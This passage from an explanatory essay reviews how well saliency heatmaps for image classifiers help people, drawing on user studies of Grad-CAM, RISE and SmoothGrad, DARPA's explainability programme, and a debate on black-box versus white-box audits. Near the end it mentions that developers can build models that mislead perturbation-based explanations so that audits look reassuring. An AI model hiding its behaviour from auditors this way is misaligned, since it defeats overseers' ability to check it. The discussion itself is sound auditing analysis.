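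The experiment also included two plant families that are hard to tell apart by leaf shape and two fox species that a standard ResNet50 often confused. The table shows the share of correct predictions in the last round.

| Task | No heatmap | Sliding-square occlusion | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf or husky | 62.9% | 78.1% | 84.1% | 78.0% |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 82.9% | 82.4% | 86.3% |
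| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8% | 55.1% | 54.1% | 61.4% |

On wolves and huskies, all three methods helped significantly. Averaged over the rounds, occlusion raised people's accuracy by 22% relative to the group without heatmaps, and Grad-CAM raised it by 34%. A control group who saw maps computed without the classifier did slightly worse than people with no map, so the benefit did not come just from having something extra to look at. The effect was moderate, with the type of map accounting for about 9% of the variation in people's scores.

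This is good evidence for the kind of heatmap that RISE produces, because occlusion also works only by hiding parts of the picture. It is consistent with the results of Adebayo and colleagues, because the snow and grass were visible in the photographs and participants could compare several maps with the classifier's mistakes. A hospital tag that appears in a small share of X-rays gives a tester much less evidence.

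### Where, but not what

Adebayo and colleagues found the blurred background much harder to detect than the tag, even when they knew it was there. This is because the blur occupies the same pixels as the background, so a map that marks the background doesn't show whether the network uses the background's content or its blurriness.

Masking regions in black cannot show which property of a region a network responds to, however many masks RISE uses. Suppose a photograph contains a patch that is both red and striped. One network returns 1 when it finds red, and another returns 1 when it finds stripes. A black cell hides the colour and the stripes together, so both networks give the same score to every masked picture and their heatmaps are identical. Telling the networks apart requires changing one property and keeping the other, for example by turning the patch blue but leaving the stripes. The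 colour-by-colour version of RISE does something similar for colour, but shape and texture would need their own edits.

Colin and colleagues suspect that this is why no method helped with the foxes. If heatmaps mark the ears of both kit foxes and red foxes, people learn that ears matter but not whether the network responds to their width, their colour or the shape of their tips. To test the idea, they compared the regions that each method highlighted for the two classes, using a standard measure of how similar two pictures look to people. The more alike the regions looked, the less the heatmaps helped, and the foxes' regions looked very similar with every method.

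This explanation is plausible but not established, because there were only three tasks. The fox task also used a network trained on a thousand classes, unlike the other two. But Colin and colleagues found that deletion scores did not explain the failure and that simpler maps were not reliably more useful, so making the maps more faithful or easier to read probably wouldn't be enough to fix it.

When classes look similar, such as two breeds of dog or two stages of a disease, a heatmap may show the correct location and still be nearly useless. In the leaf experiment, however, some of the maps helped participants who had no botanical training. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all helped significantly, although the effect was about half as large as for wolves and huskies.

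### When methods agree

Heatmaps made with different methods often have little in common, so a cautious user who trusts only what they share may have little to rely on. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports interviews with data scientists, 84% of whom said they came across conflicting explanations in their daily work. The paper calls for principled tests to help practitioners decide which of two conflicting explanations is reliable.

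One response is to train the model so that explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) introduces a way to train a model that lets developers control how much the methods disagree. This may make a new model easier to explain, but it can't help someone who has to explain an existing one. It also makes agreement a poor sign that the explanations are accurate, because the training rewards agreement itself.

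Even without such training, agreement between methods is weak evidence if they share their main choices. If RISE and LIME both use a grey fill, both maps can mark a region because the network responds to grey patches. García-Peguinho and colleagues conclude from their audio experiments that what perturbation methods measure "reflects methodological choices as much as model behaviour". Agreement is therefore most informative between methods that use different fills and leave different amounts of the picture visible.

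A disagreement between the two maps can also be informative, and averaging them would hide it. If RISE marks a region but covering that region alone barely changes the score, the network may be able to use similar evidence elsewhere in the image, as in the OR model. The user can test this by covering the region together with each of the other bright regions in turn.

### Does the map help people judge an answer?

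In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether 320 people recruited online could tell when to trust a network's answers, which is a different skill from predicting them. Each person saw a photograph, the label a ResNet-34 classifier gave it and the classifier's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Most groups also saw a heatmap or three similar photographs from the training data.

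One of the heatmap methods was the extremal perturbation search by Vedaldi and colleagues. Another group saw maps from a program that picks out the most prominent object without using the classifier. The table shows the average accuracy on everyday photographs from ImageNet and on pictures of dogs. About two thirds of the classifier's labels were wrong, many because the researchers had slightly altered the picture to fool it.

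| What people saw besides the label | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The heatmaps made little difference on ImageNet. On dogs, both the extremal perturbation maps and the similar photographs significantly reduced accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a heatmap often covers much of a dog's body without highlighting anything that distinguishes the breed. For altered pictures of dogs, all of the explanations tended to make people accept wrong labels.

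The results were better for unaltered photographs, once the researchers weighted them to match how often the classifier is right in practice. On ImageNet, the classifier alone was 80.8% accurate when a fixed confidence threshold was used to accept or reject its labels. People who saw its confidence were 84.8% accurate, and the best heatmap group was 88.8% accurate. However, people who saw the prominent-object maps also beat the classifier alone by at least six percentage points, so some of the benefit may come from directing attention to the object rather than from explaining the classifier.

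On unaltered dog pictures, the classifier alone scored 81.1%. People with heatmaps did worse, while people with similar photographs did slightly better, at 82.9%. In a follow-up with 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision, those with similar photographs also scored higher than those with Grad-CAM heatmaps, 76.7% to 68.0%, but groups of five and six people are too small to prove much.

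Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, found that people shown a heatmap often accept wrong predictions. They ran 19 studies with 950 people in total, covering Grad-CAM and three kinds of network designed to be easier to interpret. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

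In another task, participants saw four explanations for the same photograph of a bird, each for a different class, and tried to choose the correct class. The researchers hid the class names so that people had to use the explanations. People with Grad-CAM maps chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network had classified the bird correctly, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

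*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of these studies. It argues that people's ratings of vague qualities are unreliable and that the study misrepresented how some of the networks reach their decisions. These objections concern networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, so they do little to weaken the Grad-CAM results, especially those from the four-way choice.

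A perfectly faithful heatmap could also fail this test, because it shows what the network used, and a network can use the right part of the image and still give the wrong answer. The map of the black sheep was useful because anyone can see that the animal isn't a cow. Someone who can't tell two species of bird apart has no similar way to notice when the network confuses them.

People still like explanations. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would switch to it. Participants wanted an extra 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. This preference could be harmful, since the explanations often persuaded them to accept wrong answers.

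### What DARPA learned from 12,700 people

DARPA's programme ran user studies on a much larger scale, though they covered many kinds of explanation besides heatmaps. Turek counts about 12,700 participants, of whom 10,800 worked alone, for example on a crowdsourcing website, and 1,900 worked with a researcher's guidance. The participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved participants' performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make it worse.

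Turek also reports that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were especially useful in unusual cases. This seems to conflict with the results of Kim and colleagues, whose participants did hardly better than chance when the AI was wrong. Turek's slides don't give effect sizes or separate the types of explanation, so the conflict may arise only because his results combine different types. People who already know the subject can use an explanation to catch a mistake, but most of Kim and colleagues' participants were not bird experts.

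Some of the programme's clearest successes didn't depend on people reading heatmaps. One team showed radiologists examples that taught them how a system diagnosed a collapsed lung, and they became better at predicting the system's diagnoses than at predicting the condition. Another team, which included Petsiuk and Saenko, used explanation methods in a technique called Guided Zoom to correct a classifier automatically. It compares the evidence behind a prediction with the evidence that the classifier used in training. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

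DARPA had also hoped for a computational model of how people understand explanations, which it could check against these studies. According to Gunning and colleagues, this proved too ambitious, and the psychology team produced descriptive models instead. Nobody can yet predict whether a particular heatmap will help a particular user, so a developer has to run a study with the intended users and their real task to find out.

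### Can an auditor work from outside?

An auditor has to decide whether a system is safe or fair enough to use, but can often only query it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more than queries. An auditor with the weights can search for failures much more efficiently, examine the network's internal workings and retrain it slightly to uncover hidden abilities.

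Some examples from heatmaps support this view. Someone with internal access can drop a transformer's tokens instead of choosing a fill for the hidden parts of the image, and can check whether a feature inside the network responds to stripes or to colour.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because testing a system from outside provides concrete evidence about that particular system. The same test works whatever is inside the model, is easy to repeat many times, and avoids some of the risks of handing over the weights. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more than black-box access. The two positions can both be right, since such access can be necessary without being sufficient.

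It goes further and says that the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is true when an auditor submits a realistic photograph to the same version that customers use, but not when the auditor makes a RISE map, because that requires thousands of half-hidden photographs, which no customer submits.

A developer can also build a model to mislead perturbation-based explanations, so a reassuring heatmap is weak evidence when the developer has a reason to hide something.

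Outside tests are therefore much better at proving a flaw exists than at ruling one out. If a map highlights a hospital tag, and replacing the tag with another hospital's changes the diagnosis, the auditor has proved there is a real problem without needing the weights. If no map shows anything suspicious, the network may still rely on a misleading clue that was missing from the test images or was in the same place as something that looks legitimate.
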